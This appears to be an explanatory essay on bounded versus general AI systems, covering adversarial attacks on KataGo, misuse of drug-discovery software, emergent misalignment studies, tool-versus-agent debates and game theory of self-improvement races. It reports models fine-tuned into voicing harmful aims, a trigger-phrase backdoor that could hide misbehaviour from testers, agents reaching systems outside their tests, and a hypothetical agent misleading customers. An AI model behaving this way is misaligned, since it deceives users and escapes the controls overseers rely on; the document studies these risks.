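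Amateurs could beat the attacking program, but it beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Playing against itself had taught KataGo to answer good moves but had seldom exposed it to this odd plan.

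In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. They then trained new attacking programs against each defended version:

| Defence | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

Some defences worked against the old attacks, but none withstood a new attacker. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on surrounding a ring, so the researchers had not removed a weakness they already knew about.

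A system can therefore be superhuman on average and still have serious weaknesses, even in a domain with fixed rules. KataGo's limited domain kept the consequences small, because the worst it could do was lose a game of Go. People would also look for weaknesses in a bounded system that approves payments or detects intruders, and they could gain much more from exploiting them than a win at Go.

A bounded domain also does not prevent misuse. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with software that their company used to search for new medicines. The software normally penalised toxic molecules. When they made it reward toxicity instead, it proposed about 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. They did not make any of the molecules. The software was narrow and did what its users asked, so limits on its abilities would not stop people who wanted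 a poison. The company could only control who used the software and who could obtain the chemicals.

### A narrow task does not make a model narrow

KataGo can only play Go, but many newer products use a general language model for one task. Developers often fine-tune the model for that task, which can change its behaviour on other tasks.

Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on 6,000 programming requests and answers. Each answer contained code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

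On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. Some called for AI to enslave people. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. On a broader set, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent, so the 20 per cent figure is not a good estimate of how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

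Models fine-tuned on secure code did not develop the problem, and neither did models trained to write the same insecure code for users who said they needed it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore does not explain the change. It seems to matter that the model was giving this code to people who had not asked for it, and it may have learned a more general habit of acting against the user.

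Another version learned to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular phrase. It also misbehaved on other subjects, but almost only when that phrase was present. A company that tested the model without knowing the phrase could have concluded that it was safe.

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, tested a similar effect in Gemma3-4B, a small model that accepts text and images. They fine-tuned it on 1,500 examples containing racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. They asked it 250 questions about unrelated photographs. Another model scored each answer for misalignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of three attempts. The average score was 1.4 before fine-tuning and 70.7 afterwards. On 150 questions without images, the fine-tuned model scored 41.2.

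These scores measure severity, so they aren't directly comparable with Betley and colleagues' percentages. The result is also less surprising, because the training examples were openly racist, whereas insecure code has no obvious connection with enslaving people. But Gulati and Raval found that testing only text can miss the damage. After their lightest form of fine-tuning, the model scored 1.2 on text, close to the original model's score, but 39.1 on images.

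The paper also reports the same score, 39.12, for a different model trained on a mixture in which only 10 per cent of the examples were harmful. The match may be a coincidence or a mistake, so this is weak evidence about how little harmful material is enough to cause misbehaviour. Further training on harmless examples reduced the misbehaviour but did not eliminate it.

Suppose an airline trains a model to steer customers towards expensive flights without telling them about cheaper ones, and uses it in an agent that can only rebook flights. The model might also begin to mislead customers about refunds, although nobody trained it to do so. The agent still couldn't empty a customer's bank account, because it has no access to one. But if the airline used the same model in a product with more access, the bad behaviour would carry over.

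Limits on a general model can also fail. During tests in 2026, several general agents reached real computer systems outside the test. A narrow system could not leave its domain even without a barrier. AlphaFold, for example, can only predict the structures of molecules. But a general model in a bounded product may be able to leave its domain if the barrier fails.

### Tools, agents and services

Bounded systems could be safer and still lose to less restricted competitors. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), where he predicted that agents, which act for themselves, would beat tools, which only advise people.

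The first is economic. Suppose a system finds a profitable trade available for only a tenth of a second. A tool could show it to a trader, who would be too late to use it, while an agent could make the trade itself. Even when there is plenty of time, a person costs money and may make the decision worse. A company that insists on human approval would then lose business to one that doesn't.

Gwern's second argument is that a system can learn faster if it chooses which examples to study, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend more time on. These choices are also actions, and a system can improve them by learning from the results. If so, developers who restrict AI systems to being tools would get systems that are less intelligent as well as slower.

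Drexler thinks customers want services and have little use for a general agent. A hospital that needed its scans read and its operating theatres planned could buy a service for each. It would gain little from one agent that could do both and also decide how to run the hospital.

He also argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. A navy might need a system that can shoot down a missile within seconds, but a government usually has longer to decide whether to go to war. AI advisers could use that time to prepare several plans, and asking a person to choose between them would add little delay. Leaders also have their own reasons to keep the decision.

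This is a good reply for rare, slow decisions, but it is weaker where many small decisions add up to a strategy. If a retailer lets software set thousands of prices every hour, its managers may never separately decide what kind of business it should be. Drexler also accepts that competition may favour AI systems whose messages are appealing in harmful ways. An AI adviser with no authority to act could still gain great influence if its developer rewarded it whenever people took its advice.

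Drexler answers the argument about learning by separating a system's development from its use. Driverless cars can send their driving data to a central laboratory, where developers use it to train the next version for the whole fleet. No car has to experiment on the road or rewrite its own software. Agents could still choose experiments in the laboratory, but the product they helped build could be bounded. This would keep much of the advantage that Gwern describes, though somebody would have to control the agents in the laboratory.

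Gwern's argument is also about agents, which need not be general. A Waymo car makes its own decisions many times a second but can only drive. People could replace tools with agents in every industry and still keep each one within a bounded domain.

The pressure towards general models comes more from cost. Suppose a developer can build a specialised system for £1 million per task, or spend £50 million on a general model and then £100,000 adapting it to each task. The general model is cheaper if the developer has 56 or more tasks. A specialised model may cost less to run, so it could still be the better choice for a task that people repeat millions of times. But a developer with many customers has a strong reason to put one general model inside all its products, even if each product is bounded.

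Companies also gain by extending the domain itself. Waymo's driverless cars covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024, according to figures Teoh and colleagues cite. The company added San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities, then freeways. A taxi that can use freeways is more useful, and each extension looks small beside what the cars can already do. California's ban shows that someone with evidence of a problem and the power to act on it can reverse an extension. The ban was easier to impose because the cars' domain was a matter of public record.

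### When starting self-improvement is a Prisoner's Dilemma

Expanding driverless taxis too fast mostly harms people near the cars, but one company's decision about recursive self-improvement could harm everyone, including its rivals. Some participants at the October 2026 meeting on AI safety called this a Prisoner's Dilemma and others disagreed, so Conitzer worked out when the description fits.

In his game, two players each decide whether to start the process. They could be companies or countries. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1. Each process also causes an expected damage of *r* to both players, whoever started it, and if both start, the damage to each is 2*r*. A player's total is therefore 1 − 2*r* if both start, 1 − *r* if only that player starts, −*r* if only the other does, and 0 if neither does. Here are the totals for three levels of danger:

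| Damage from each process (*r*) | Both start | Only you start | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When *r* is 3/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the other player holds back, you get 1/4 by starting and 0 by holding back. If the other player starts, you lose 1/2 by starting and 3/4 by holding back. Starting is better for you in both cases, and the other player can reason in the same way. So you both start and each lose 1/2, although neither of you would have lost anything if you had both held back.

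When *r* is 1/4, each player still does better by starting, but both gain 1/2. There is no dilemma, because they prefer this to neither starting. When *r* is 3/2, starting makes a player worse off whatever the other does, so a selfish player who understood the danger would hold back without any agreement.

More generally, starting changes a player's own total by 1 − *r*, so each player gains by starting if *r* is below 1. Both players starting is worse than neither starting if *r* is above 1/2. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Adding players widens this range. With ten players whose damages add up, everyone starting is worse than nobody starting if *r* is above 1/10, but each player still gains by starting if *r* is below 1.

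These results depend on the damages adding up, and they might not. Perhaps any process of this kind would end humanity, or perhaps none would, and nobody knows which. A second process would then add no danger. Conitzer works out this case with *r* at 3/2:

| | The other starts | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You start | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| You hold back | −3/2 | 0 |

Now the best choice depends on the other player. If the other player holds back, it's best to hold back too. If the other player starts, you will suffer the damage anyway, so it's better to start and get the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Both players would prefer that neither started, and neither has a reason to break an agreement to hold back as long as the other keeps it. If the damages don't add up at all, no value of *r* produces a Prisoner's Dilemma, because whenever one player would gain by starting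 alone, both would also be better off if both started than if neither did.

Conitzer compares this case to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but a single lit candle could burn the house down. If one tenant is going to light candles anyway, the other loses nothing more by lighting some too. He thinks it would be crazy to end up in this situation, and his best explanation is habit. Perhaps the tenants had always lit tiny candles safely, and then the shops started selling only large ones. AI companies may likewise expect everyone to press ahead with recursive self-improvement because everyone pressed ahead with earlier, less dangerous work.

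He suspects the truth lies between the two assumptions. Suppose a second process adds half as much damage as the first. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between 2/3 and 1, and a Stag Hunt when it is between 1 and 2. When *r* is above 2, holding back is better whatever the other player does.

How to prevent a race depends on which game the players are in. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by secretly breaking an agreement, so the players need inspections and penalties. In a Stag Hunt, good evidence that the other side is holding back may be enough. If starting would hurt even the player who starts, people mainly need to convince that player of the danger.

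Convincing them may be the hardest part, because nobody knows what *r* is. A company that thinks *r* is 1/4 will start, even if its rival thinks *r* is 3/2 and would never go first. In a Stag Hunt, the rival may then start too. The game also gives both players the same benefit and the same damage, but a company that is falling behind might think it has more to gain from taking the risk.

Real companies may never face a single decision to start. They can automate one more part of their research each month, and every step may look like ordinary progress. Conitzer suggests that people could create a definite decision by agreeing on a clear red line beforehand. Others would need to be able to observe whether a company had crossed it, as California could observe whether Waymo's cars were on freeways when it barred them from driving there.
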